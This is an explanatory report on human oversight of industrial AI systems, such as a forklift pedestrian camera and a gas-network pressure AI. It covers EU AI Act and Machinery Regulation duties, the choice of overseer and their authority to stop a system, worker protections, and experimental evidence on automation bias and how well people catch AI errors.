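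Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs, if they control them, for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Six months looks too short for the gas AI. If it misjudged a frost in January, the company could delete the logs in July, before anyone had a reason to check them the next winter. Keeping them for a year would at least let engineers compare one winter with the next.

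Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be "subject to" its use. This clearly covers software that ranks forklift drivers, but it is less clear whether it covers a control-room operator who supervises an AI that makes no decisions about staff. Telling the operators anyway is safer, since they can hardly oversee a system they don't know about. The Act requires only that employers inform workers and their representatives, but national law may also require consultation or agreement. If an AI system listed in Annex III makes or supports decisions about particular people, the deployer must also inform those people. A driver whose next shift depends on a score should therefore be told that an AI helped to produce it.

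Some employers seem unaware that these duties are theirs. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article by an adviser to deployers, describes a common belief that compliance is "the vendor's job". The adviser expects that, in practice, companies will be tested on whether they can show how they use, monitor and log each system. This is one consultant's experience, and the article doesn't count how many companies hold the belief, but the mistake is easy to make because most of the Act's high-risk requirements do fall on the provider.

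### When an employer becomes the provider

An employer can take on the provider's duties without developing any AI. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, an employer does so if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

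Rebranding is the simplest case. If a utility group buys a pressure AI and supplies it to its subsidiaries under the group's name, the group becomes the provider. A contract can leave the provider's work with the original developer, but Article 25 mentions this option only for rebranding.

Retraining is harder to judge. The Act treats a modification as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. The instructions must list any changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance. If they list retraining each summer on the customer's own data, within limits the provider has tested, the gas company can let the model retrain and remain a deployer. If the company's data scientists retrain the model on their own initiative, and it then behaves differently in a frost,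 the company may well have become a provider.

Repurposing is probably the greatest risk in Case B. Suppose the company buys the advisory version, which is probably not high-risk, and after a good year connects its output directly to the governors. Even if the software hasn't changed, the company has turned a recommendation tool into one that controls the network, so it has plausibly become the provider of a high-risk system.

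The company must then take on a provider's duties as well as supervise the system. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces Article 16, lists duties such as putting the system through a conformity assessment, drawing up an EU declaration of conformity, affixing the CE marking and taking corrective action. The company must also meet Article 14 itself, by building the override and stop functions that the advisory tool may never have needed.

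It would need the first provider's help for that. The Act already required the first provider to cooperate with the new one in general terms, and the European Union regulation now specifies what this includes. Where relevant, the first provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. The legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the new cooperation provisions first appeared in the final compromise between the EU institutions. There may therefore be little preparatory material to help interpret them.

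A developer is exempt from the duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of sale might be enough, and any cautious vendor of advisory software will presumably include it. The gas company in the example would then have all the provider's duties but no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them. The exemption makes less sense where the system was already high-risk when the employer bought it, so a company that rebrands or retrains such a system should have a stronger claim to cooperation.

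A manufacturer of products such as pressure equipment becomes the provider of any AI it sells in them under its own name. An employer that buys a boiler with built-in AI can therefore deal with the boiler maker, even if another company wrote the software.

Article 25 also requires providers to have a written agreement with any third party whose models, tools, services or components go into a high-risk system, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, notes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. A gas company that becomes a provider by accident would have to secure these agreements after choosing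 its suppliers, when it has little bargaining power.

### The fines

According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, most breaches of provider and deployer duties carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. This maximum applies to an employer that ignores Article 26 and to a provider whose system does not meet Article 14. Supplying misleading information carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. The highest level, €35 million or 7%, is for prohibited uses of AI and has little to do with oversight. In July 2026 the European Union added breaches of the new cooperation and written-agreement rules to the €15 million level.

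The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. The 2026 regulation extended the lower limit to companies that have just outgrown that category, except for prohibited uses. For example, a gas company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for poor oversight. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million that supplied it with a badly designed system could be fined at most €600,000.

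These are maximums. Member States write the detailed rules, which may include warnings and non-monetary measures. Liability law determines whether a breach also helps an injured person win damages.

### The Machinery Regulation's own rules

The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive, applies from 20 January 2027. It already contains requirements on supervision, apart from any the Commission may add for AI. It governs the driverless trucks that are replacing some forklifts, but not the gas AI, which is not a machine.

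For autonomous mobile machinery, Annex III of the consolidated text (European Union, 2026) requires, where relevant, a "supervisory function", meaning a device through which a person can watch the machine remotely and order it only to stop, start, or move to a safe position and safe state. The device must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working. It must also give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the operation and warn of present or impending danger that needs intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

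This differs sharply from Article 14, which gives the overseer broad powers to override the AI. The driverless truck's control system must perform its safety functions by itself, even while it carries out the supervisor's orders. The truck must also run in an enclosed zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment. These rules probably exist because a remote supervisor would often react too late to save someone who steps in front of a truck.

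However, the supervisory function only has to be active. The definition describes surveillance as "non permanent", and the rules don't limit how many trucks one person may supervise. A warehouse could comply while the supervisor was looking at another screen, so the alerts are very important.

The forklift in Case A has a driver, so the supervisory function does not apply to it, but other requirements do. Where warning devices are essential for safety, the manufacturer must provide a way to check that they work and must make any failure apparent to the operator. This helps when a camera stops working, but much less when a working camera fails to recognise a person.

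The Machinery Regulation is also more specific than Article 14 about the needs of people who monitor machines. Manufacturers must minimise fatigue and stress, taking into account principles such as "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour should communicate what it is going to do and why. The manufacturer must also reduce risks in a fixed order, first through design, then through protective measures, and finally by informing users of the remaining risks and any training they need. It therefore cannot choose a warning in the manual over a feasible engineering solution, whereas Article 14 alone leaves the provider more choice.

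The regulation describes machines that change through learning as having "self-evolving behaviour". The risk assessment must cover any hazards from the machine's intended evolution that are foreseeable when it goes on sale. An independent body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has fully or partially self-evolving behaviour.

But Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation does not define the term, and argues that it covers much more than many technologists assume. On a narrow reading, it covers only systems that keep learning in use. On a broad one, it could also cover a camera whose makers trained its model once and then left it unchanged. The camera in Case A would need independent assessment on the broad reading. On the narrow reading, it would count only as a device that detects people, and a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards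 could generally assess it itself. The narrow reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "evolving", and Intertek has a commercial interest in the broad one because it sells assessments. But a manufacturer that relies on the narrow reading takes a risk until the Commission or a court settles the question.

The penalties differ too. The Machinery Regulation sets no EU-wide maximum and leaves the amounts to Member States, which may impose criminal penalties for serious infringements. These penalties apply to companies that make, import or distribute machines. An employer that supervises a driverless truck badly is instead accountable under workplace safety law.

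### Who must do what in Case B

The table applies the AI Act to the version in which the AI sets the gas pressures. The last row covers a company that starts with the advisory version and later automates it.

| Task | Provider | Gas company |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight measures | Identify them, then build them in or specify them for the customer | Carry out those in the instructions |
| Screens and alarms | Show operators what they need to detect and interpret errors | Monitor the system as the instructions require |
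| Override and stop | Let operators set pressures by hand and halt the AI in a safe state | Give operators the authority to do so |
| The overseer | Explain the system's limits and what to check | Assign competent, trained and authorised people, and support them |
| Input data | Specify the data the system needs | Check the sensors and other data it controls |
| Risks and incidents | Disclose foreseeable risks and correct faults | Suspend use if a risk appears; report risks and serious incidents |
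| Logs | Build in logging and explain how to use it | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Workers | No direct duty | Inform affected workers and their representatives before use |
| Connecting the advisory version to the governors | Cooperate, unless it has ruled out high-risk use | Take on the provider's duties as well |

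## Who should the overseer be, and what authority do they need?

Article 26 of the AI Act requires the employer to appoint competent people with authority and support, but does not specify which job they should hold. A forklift driver, a shift supervisor and an engineer at the supplier would each notice different faults. The overseer must also feel free to act, which depends partly on how the company treats people who stop a machine unnecessarily.

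### What counts as oversight

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define a human overseer as someone with systematic preparation who is placed to watch the system attentively and can step in where that would substantially reduce the risks from AI. This definition excludes a worker who happens to stand near a robot and someone who clicks "approve" on every recommendation without judging it.

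They call a person who must approve each action a gate, and one who monitors a system that acts on its own a switch. Suppose the gas AI in Case B applies each new schedule unless the operator objects within ten minutes. This changes the operator from a gate to a switch, even though the screen may look much like one used for approvals.

On this account, only the switch role is oversight. An operator who approves recommendations is part of the process, and can also oversee it, but is then partly checking their own work. This is narrower than everyday usage and probably narrower than the AI Act. The Act mentions automation bias particularly for systems that make recommendations, so it seems to expect oversight of those too. Baum and Laux do not set out to interpret the Act's terms. Still, an employer cannot show that anyone was overseeing the system just by showing that somebody pressed a button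 each time.

If the camera in Case A triggers the forklift's brake in a fraction of a second, nobody can oversee that decision as it happens. Baum and Laux discuss emergency braking in an autonomous vehicle, where a person can still influence the decision beforehand by adjusting the sensitivity or the trigger distance. In the warehouse, that person would be whoever sets the warning zones. Baum and Laux count this as continuing involvement only if someone can review how the system behaves and revise the settings, so a technician who configures the camera once and never returns is not overseeing it.

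### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can make a relevant difference, for instance with a stop button on a factory robot. A broken button gives them no such power, and nor does a workplace that routinely ignores their interventions.
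- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation to recognise the risk and the action that would reduce it. They don't need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out. Lack of sleep can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Hitting the stop button by reflex still counts.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other interests.

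The AI Act covers the last condition least. Sterz and colleagues find little direct equivalent in its text, which regulates conduct rather than intentions. A company could therefore meet the Act's wording and still assign oversight of a production line to a supervisor whose bonus depends on the line's output. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may not be able to prevent poor oversight by people with conflicting interests, although a more satisfying job could make good intentions more likely. The employer has more influence here than the designer because it decides what the bonus depends on.

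These conditions come from conceptual analysis, not from measurements of overseers at work, and they do not specify how much knowledge or power is enough. They are most useful for identifying what an overseer lacks. A forklift driver may be able and willing to brake but learn too late that a pedestrian has stepped out from behind boxes. A gas operator may see a problem hours ahead but lack permission to switch off the AI.

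### Comparing the candidates

The table describes typical industrial jobs, though a particular site may divide the work differently.

| Candidate | What they can see | How fast they can act | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine operator | The machine and its surroundings, apart from blind spots | Seconds | Personal safety favours stopping; output targets favour carrying on |
| Shift supervisor | Several machines, the staff and the backlog | Minutes | Usually answers for the shift's output |
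| Control-room operator | The whole process, through sensors and alarms | Seconds to minutes | Wants to avoid both an accident and an unplanned shutdown |
| Remote operations centre | Several sites, but only through the data link | Seconds to minutes, if the link works | Little personal danger; may have to divide attention between sites |
| Process engineer | Trends and the AI's behaviour over weeks | Hours to days | May have chosen or tuned the AI |
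| Safety officer | Near misses, accident reports and risk assessments | Hours to days | Less tied to output, but may report to someone who is |
| Provider's support staff | The model's workings and faults at other customers | Depends on the contract | Their employer wants to keep the system running and avoid blame |

The people who can act fastest often know least about the AI. A forklift driver can't tell whether the camera missed someone because of a dirty lens or because of how the developers trained the model. The driver can brake without knowing the cause, but it matters a great deal the next morning, when somebody must decide whether the other trucks can stay in use. The safety officer is better placed than the driver to make that decision, with advice from an engineer and the provider.

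In Case B, the control-room operator is the obvious choice because they can both see the network and change its pressures. The weakness of this choice is that the operator's judgment may not be independent of the AI. Baum and Laux describe a clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has gradually adapted to the predictions of an early-warning system. Such a person may overlook what the system overlooks. The same could happen to a gas operator who has never managed a winter without the AI, so it would help to have an engineer who can estimate demand by another method.

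Staff at a remote centre can notice that the same model has gone wrong in two towns on the same evening, which neither local operator would see. But they can't smell gas or hear a failing bearing, so someone on site should also be able to stop the equipment. The provider's staff can be indispensable in finding the cause of a fault, but they should not make the final decision on whether to switch off their own company's product. They may also not know when a repair crew has closed part of the network.

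When software ranks forklift drivers, their shift supervisor has useful information that the software lacks, such as that a blocked aisle slowed everybody down. But the supervisor may also rely on the ranking to fill the most important shifts. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where an HR manager has to guard against unfairness and also select the best candidates. A supervisor from another shift would have less at stake when reviewing a disputed score.

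### Oversight by a team

No single candidate has all the speed, knowledge and independence that oversight ideally needs, so employers may have to combine several overseers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns and changes the system or how people use it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In Case A, the driver could brake, an engineer could review missed detections across the fleet, and the safety officer could check that the warehouse follows the manufacturer's instructions.

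Baum and Laux recommend layers of oversight particularly where the person running a process is the only one who could plausibly oversee it in real time. Someone more independent can then review the operator's decisions from a distance. Baum and Laux also suggest showing operators where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark, which could interrupt a habit of agreeing with the AI.

However, a slower layer of oversight cannot replace a fast one. A monthly review of the cameras, for example, cannot stop a truck that is about to hit a pedestrian. A team can also leave a gap if each member assumes another is watching, which is one reason Gaube and colleagues want organisations to allocate oversight tasks explicitly.

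The choice of team also depends on the kind of help it should provide. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when the AI fails and detecting errors while it appears to work. A control-room operator who can run the network by hand may be excellent at taking over but poor at detecting errors.

### When the overseer is also in danger

The person responsible for stopping a robot arm may be the worker beside it, whom it could hit. This has some advantages, because nobody is closer to the danger or has a stronger reason to prevent it. But the worker will often be looking at the workpiece while working, and if the arm pins them against a bench, the stop button may be out of reach.

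*Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (1989), the basic EU law on workplace safety, requires employers to combat risks at source and to give collective protective measures priority over individual ones. Workers must also look after themselves and others, but this duty does not reduce the employer's responsibility. Workers should have a stop button, but a fence, a speed limit or automatic detection should come first, so that their safety does not depend mainly on their own alertness.

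Drivers rated by software face a different problem, because the harm is to their pay or job. They should be able to challenge their scores, and they may be the first to notice that the scores are wrong. But they can't oversee their own ratings, because the result affects them too directly.

### The authority to stop

An employer should spell out what an overseer may stop, because a rule like "stop if unsafe" leaves a new operator on the night shift to guess. In Case B, reasonable suspicion should be enough for the operator to switch from the AI to manual control. Cutting off gas to a district is a much larger decision and may justify a call to a second person. In a factory, the rule should distinguish between stopping a robot, its cell and the whole line.

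The driver in Case A has a few seconds at most, which is too little time to get approval before acting. The gas operator may have time to telephone a manager, but requiring approval would let somebody who is not looking at the screen overrule somebody who is. The rule for restarting the AI matters almost as much, because the overseer's decision to stop it has little effect if a supervisor can switch it back on as soon as production falls behind. The person who authorises the restart should have investigated the cause of the stop and should preferably not be responsible for that shift's output.

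Overseers who have the right to stop a system may still not use it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers may let a bad output stand if they must file a report after overriding it and doubt that they could justify the override. But they also expect that having to explain their conduct could make overseers more attentive. They present both effects as plausible rather than measured. To keep overseers attentive while discouraging overrides less, an employer could log overrides automatically and ask for only a sentence of explanation. It could also ask for an explanation when an operator carries on after a warning, so that overriding isn't always more work than doing nothing.

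*Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone-oversight experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. The finding concerns their perceptions, not how often they intervened, and a drone experiment cannot reproduce the pressure of a late order. Still, the finding suggests that overseers who learn they can't really stop the machine may no longer see preventing its accidents as their responsibility.

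Production pressure could discourage people from stopping the line, since a stop may cost colleagues their bonus and leaves the next shift with a backlog. An employer can check its records for this effect by comparing stops on busy and quiet days. If people stop the line less often when it is behind schedule, but faults are just as common, they are probably holding back. A site with no stops may be very safe, or its workers may not believe they are allowed to stop anything.

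Protection from reprisal has to cover stops that turn out to be unnecessary, because an overseer who waits for certainty will often wait too long. Reprisals can be milder than dismissal, such as worse shifts or a poor appraisal. Where software rates people on output, a reprisal can happen without a manager's involvement, because the system may record the stop as downtime and lower the operator's score. Employers should exclude safety stops from these ratings but still investigate any that look reckless.

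The overseer also needs enough time and staff to exercise their authority. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer with only a few seconds to respond to a warning may not understand it, and in extreme cases may not manage to press the button. An operator with several other screens to watch can run into the same problem even if the AI's faults develop slowly. The overseer needs a contact who will answer at night. If nobody answers, the AI should stay off until somebody has dealt with the problem.

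### Legal protection in an ordinary factory

The 1989 European Union directive applies to all sectors, including industry, whether or not an AI system is high-risk. Article 8 requires employers to enable workers to stop work or leave at once when they face serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. Employers may not ask them to resume work while a serious and imminent danger remains, unless the case is exceptional and well-founded. Workers must not suffer any disadvantage for leaving a dangerous area in these circumstances.

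Article 8 also covers protecting others. If there is serious and imminent danger and workers cannot contact their immediate superior, they must be able to take appropriate steps with the knowledge and technical means they have. They must not suffer for this either, unless they acted carelessly or negligently.

Article 8 should protect a forklift driver who brakes sharply to avoid a pedestrian and damages the load. It is less clear that it protects a driver who refuses to use the truck the next morning because the camera missed somebody. The fault may be serious, but the danger may no longer be imminent. The gas operator who distrusts tonight's forecast on a mild afternoon has an even weaker claim to protection, particularly if they can phone a superior. Article 8 protects people better in an emergency than when they act early to prevent one, although early action is a large part of the purpose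 of oversight. Member States can give workers more protection than the directive does.

Under the same directive, workers must report shortcomings in protection arrangements and must not arbitrarily disconnect safety devices. A driver who switches off an over-sensitive camera could therefore be in breach. The driver would be in a much stronger position with written authority to disable it in defined circumstances.

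Article 7 may also protect overseers. Under it, employers must designate workers to help prevent occupational risks, must give them adequate time and means, and must not disadvantage them for this work. These workers are typically safety officers, but an employer could plausibly designate the overseer of a robot cell as well. The article fits Case B less well, because the people most at risk there are customers.

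The EU has a more suitable rule, but only for platform work. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires digital labour platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions effectively. Overseers must have the authority to override those decisions. They are protected from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing this work, and need not show that anyone was in imminent danger. Article 26 of the AI Act requires that overseers have authority and support, but does not expressly give them comparable protection.

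An ordinary factory is not a digital labour platform. The directive defines one as a business that provides a service at a customer's request, at least partly online, and organises individuals' paid work as an essential part of that service. The business must also use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. If a warehouse finds its temporary pickers through an app, the company behind the app may qualify. The overseers that company appoints would then be protected, but the warehouse's own shift supervisor would not. The rule also concerns decisions about workers, so it would not help somebody who stops a robot.

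Member States had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. On that day the Commission urged them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. Some countries may be late. Romania's labour ministry has put a draft emergency ordinance out for consultation, according to StartupCafe's *România schimbă regulile de business pentru platforme*.

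### Proposals to extend the protection

The EU may soon consider similar rules for conventional workplaces. In *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (December 2025), the European Parliament asked the Commission for legislation on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work. According to the resolution, 27.4% of EU workers receive tasks through a computer system and 26.5% have their performance monitored by a computer program. The AI Act does not cover all of this software because some of it is not AI.

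Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* reports that the Commission replied with a plan for a legislative act, pending consultation with employers and unions. The subject is now one of five priority areas for a planned Quality Jobs Act. The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU’s push* gives 28 September 2026 as the end of the second consultation and lists transparency in automated decisions and limits on excessive monitoring among the ideas under discussion. According to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several instruments.

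At the end of November 2026, executive vice-president Roxana Mînzatu still hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December, according to Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*. This would only start the legislative process. Parliament and the Council would still have to agree on a text, and Member States would then need time to transpose it if it is a directive, so factory workers can't rely on any of this yet.

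An opinion piece in Social Europe argues that the act should guarantee independent human review and oblige employers to suspend harmful systems. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, reports that the European Trade Union Confederation wants the package to include a dedicated directive on AI. Such rules could help the supervisor who overrides a ranking of forklift drivers. They would do little for the operator who switches off the gas AI unless legislators define algorithmic management very broadly, because that system makes no decisions about staff.

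### The role of worker representatives

Worker representatives can influence oversight before anyone has to use a stop button. Under the 1989 directive, employers must consult workers or their representatives on how new technology will affect safety. Representatives with specific safety responsibilities can propose measures and take paid time off for their duties, and they are protected from being put at a disadvantage because of their role. If they think the employer's measures are inadequate, they can appeal to the safety authority.

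Representatives could use these rights to negotiate who may stop which machine and how the company treats mistaken stops, and they could review disputes afterwards. They would usually be poor real-time overseers because they may be elsewhere when something goes wrong, but they have some of the independence that a shift supervisor lacks.

Consultation does not give workers a veto. Social Europe's article argues that workers gain no real influence if they can only comment shortly before a system is installed, and it calls for collective bargaining over how these systems are introduced and designed. It cites an OECD experiment in three German manufacturing firms, which found that consultation among workers, managers and works councils could produce designs that preserved productivity gains and improved job quality. The findings were judgements about designs, so they don't show how the systems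 would perform in daily use.

Many workers are not even informed, let alone consulted. The European Parliament resolution notes that fewer than half of people in employment say their employer informed them about its use of digital technologies, while more than half of employers and managers say they did so. Only 18% of those employed report receiving a detailed explanation. The resolution also acknowledges that smaller companies have limited resources. A workshop with ten employees can hardly appoint an independent overseer for every shift, but it can still write down who may stop the machine and promise not to punish them for doing so.

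### A named person or the organisation?

Some of the evidence points towards naming an individual as overseer. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people, and Gaube and colleagues treat explicit assignment as part of the definition of oversight. If a whole department is responsible for watching a screen, it may go unwatched. In an OECD survey cited in the Parliament resolution, 28% of managers were concerned about unclear accountability when algorithmic management leads to a wrong decision.

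The individual overseer controls very little of what makes oversight work. The night operator does not choose the AI, design its screens or decide how many people are on duty. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor arrangements can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Sterz and colleagues propose a moral account in which an overseer is responsible only if they had the power, knowledge and self-control to act. The deployer can share that responsibility if it could also have dealt with the risk. They caution against treating this as a legal definition, and personal liability depends on separate rules.

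It therefore makes most sense to name a person for each shift who watches the system and has the authority to stop it, and a manager who is accountable for the staffing, equipment and freedom that person needs to use that authority. Saying only that "the organisation" is responsible would leave it unclear which manager is accountable, as well as who the overseer is. If an operator misses a drop in pressure because they were assigned three networks to watch alone, the first questions should go to whoever approved the rota.

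## How reliably do people catch a faulty AI system?

In experiments, people have caught from about a fifth of an AI's errors to nearly all of them. They do best when faults are easy to see and they expect faults, but an overseer in a factory or control room often has neither advantage. People also override correct outputs, so adding an overseer can increase the total number of mistakes.

### Why monitoring is hard

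The usual starting point is Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which argues that a company automates a task because a machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) quotes her verdict that this is "an impossible task". Operators can't repeat the machine's calculations as fast as the machine, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. In Case B, the operator would have to know what pressures look right for a frosty evening without calculating the demand.

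People also lose attention over time. Bainbridge cited laboratory research in which even motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. *DualFusionNet*, a paper on automated fabric inspection, gives a similar limit of 10 to 30 minutes for textile inspectors and reports that manual inspection misses 25% to 40% of defects. The paper takes these figures from other sources and uses them to promote an automated replacement for inspectors. Still, a control-room shift lasts many times longer than either limit.

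People trust a system more when it is reliable, and up to a point they should. An operator who has checked a thousand pressure schedules and found nothing wrong has good reason to think checking the next one is a waste of time. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of the research explained complacency in terms of attention. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises the review as saying that people give less attention to whatever a machine is already handling. That attention often goes to other work that needs it, so they aren't necessarily being lazy.

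Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission (following a wrong output) and errors of omission (doing nothing because the system gave no prompt). In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a conference paper on nuclear safety, Stein (2026) argues that people treat the absence of an alert as evidence that all is well, even when the system simply can't detect the problem. A forklift driver who reverses because the camera hasn't beeped is making this mistake. Errors of omission are harder to prevent than errors of commission because there is no output to question.

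People who no longer run a process also lose track of it. They may not know which valves have moved in the last hour or where the temperature is heading. Psychologists call this a loss of situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from an AI during a fault has no such time to prepare, and may be out of practice.

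Experience only partly protects people from following a faulty AI system. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training alone does not prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

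Findings about radiologists may not apply to plant operators, and much of the older research concerns autopilots and alarms that followed fixed rules. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) found that research on modern AI-driven workplaces was still limited. Most industrial experiments concern inspection, where researchers can easily count the errors.

### Inspecting products with AI

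In a 2025 experiment, *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, participants looked at images of faulty chocolate bars and decided whether to keep or discard each one. In half the trials, a heatmap showed which areas had led an AI to call the bar faulty. The heatmaps had no overall effect on how many bars people discarded, but they led people to discard more bars with large, inconspicuous faults and fewer with small, conspicuous ones. An explanation can therefore change how serious a fault seems, as well as whether anyone notices it. Since every bar was faulty, the experiment did not test whether people could catch the AI's mistakes.

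The best evidence from a real workforce comes from a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested factory workers on inspecting images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, within 35 minutes. All the workers saw a reference image of a good board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. The final sample was 48 workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience.

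Workers who saw only the score overruled 86.4% of the AI's wrong predictions, while those with the heatmap overruled 96.9%. Both groups took about five seconds per image. The workers with only the score also overruled 6.5% of the AI's correct predictions, compared with 1.4% in the heatmap group.

Many of these wrong overrides let defects through. The AI alone detected 92.9% of the defective boards, missing two of the 28. Workers with only the score detected 82.0%, missing five on average. They caught most of the AI's errors, so at least four of those five must have been defective boards that the AI had flagged and the worker then approved. Even with the heatmap, workers detected 93.0%, almost the same share as the AI alone. They caught nearly all of its misses but approved about two defective boards that it had flagged.

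The conditions were favourable because defects were more common than in the workers' normal job, a session was too short for serious fatigue, and nobody had spent months learning to trust the AI. Senoner and colleagues also excluded two people who approved every board. That was reasonable for comparing the displays, but an employer would want to know about them. Adding the excluded participants back did not change the main conclusions.

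The heatmaps in Zug were usually informative. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested the effect of misplaced highlights. In two experiments, each with 30 people from a university participant pool, participants had five seconds to find a fault in a tray of 81 chocolate bars. They first saw a simulated AI's verdict on whether the tray was faulty, and in half the trials with AI support a red box marked the supposed fault.

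In the second experiment, which used only faults that were hard to see, a correct box cut the error rate from 32.7% to 1.9%, while a misplaced box raised it from 29.3% to 54.1%. In the trials with a misplaced box, the AI was right that the tray contained a fault, but the box marked the wrong place. People looked in the box, found an intact bar and often concluded that the whole tray was fine. Eye tracking supports this explanation, since people looked at the actual fault in 53.6% of these trials, compared with 74.9% without the box.

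In the same experiment, people were much worse at noticing faults the AI had missed than at correcting its false alarms. When the AI reported a fault that did not exist, people corrected it more than 90% of the time. When it missed a real fault, they found the fault in only 57% of trials without highlights and 49% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. A false alarm gives people something to check, whereas after a miss they have to search the whole tray.

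Müller and colleagues did not test experienced inspectors, a real AI or rare faults. Two-thirds of the trays were faulty, so participants had good reason to keep looking, but one participant still fell asleep and had to be replaced.

### Taking advice in a control room

Control rooms are harder to study because there is rarely one correct answer. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues had 47 people handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, in three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each (*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, 2024). In one scenario, the nitrogen supply to a methanol tank failed and the pressure began to drop. Everyone had the written procedures on screen, and one group also had an AI that identified the probable cause and recommended a setting.

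The AI group reacted and recovered faster, and followed the expert response more closely. But the plant ended in much the same condition in both groups, and the measure of overall performance was higher without the AI. Situation awareness was greater with the AI according to the abstract, but lower according to the detailed results. The analysis was exploratory and used each person's average across the three scenarios, so even the clearer differences are best treated as hypotheses to test in a larger trial.

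Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as optimal, so the experiment did not test whether operators could catch bad advice. An operator who followed the suggestions without thinking would have done well. Eye tracking showed that people with the AI tended to look at its suggestions rather than the procedures, though some participants checked the two against each other. Relying on the suggestions is sensible if they are always right, but an operator would need the procedures to recognise a wrong one.

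Case B differs even more from these conditions. Its operator monitors an AI that acts by itself and might run for a whole winter before making a serious mistake. A session of under 20 minutes can't show how alert the operator would be after months of monitoring.

### Does an overseer reduce errors?

A short calculation shows whether an overseer improves on the AI alone. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the overseer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides. The errors that remain are the ones the overseer misses plus the ones the overseer adds:

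overseen error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the overseer catches 60% of its errors. If the overseer also overrides 1% of the correct outputs, the error rate with oversight is 0.8% + 0.98% = 1.78%, only slightly below the AI's 2% without oversight. If the overseer overrides 2% of the correct outputs, the rate rises to 0.8% + 1.96% = 2.76%, which is worse than having no overseer.

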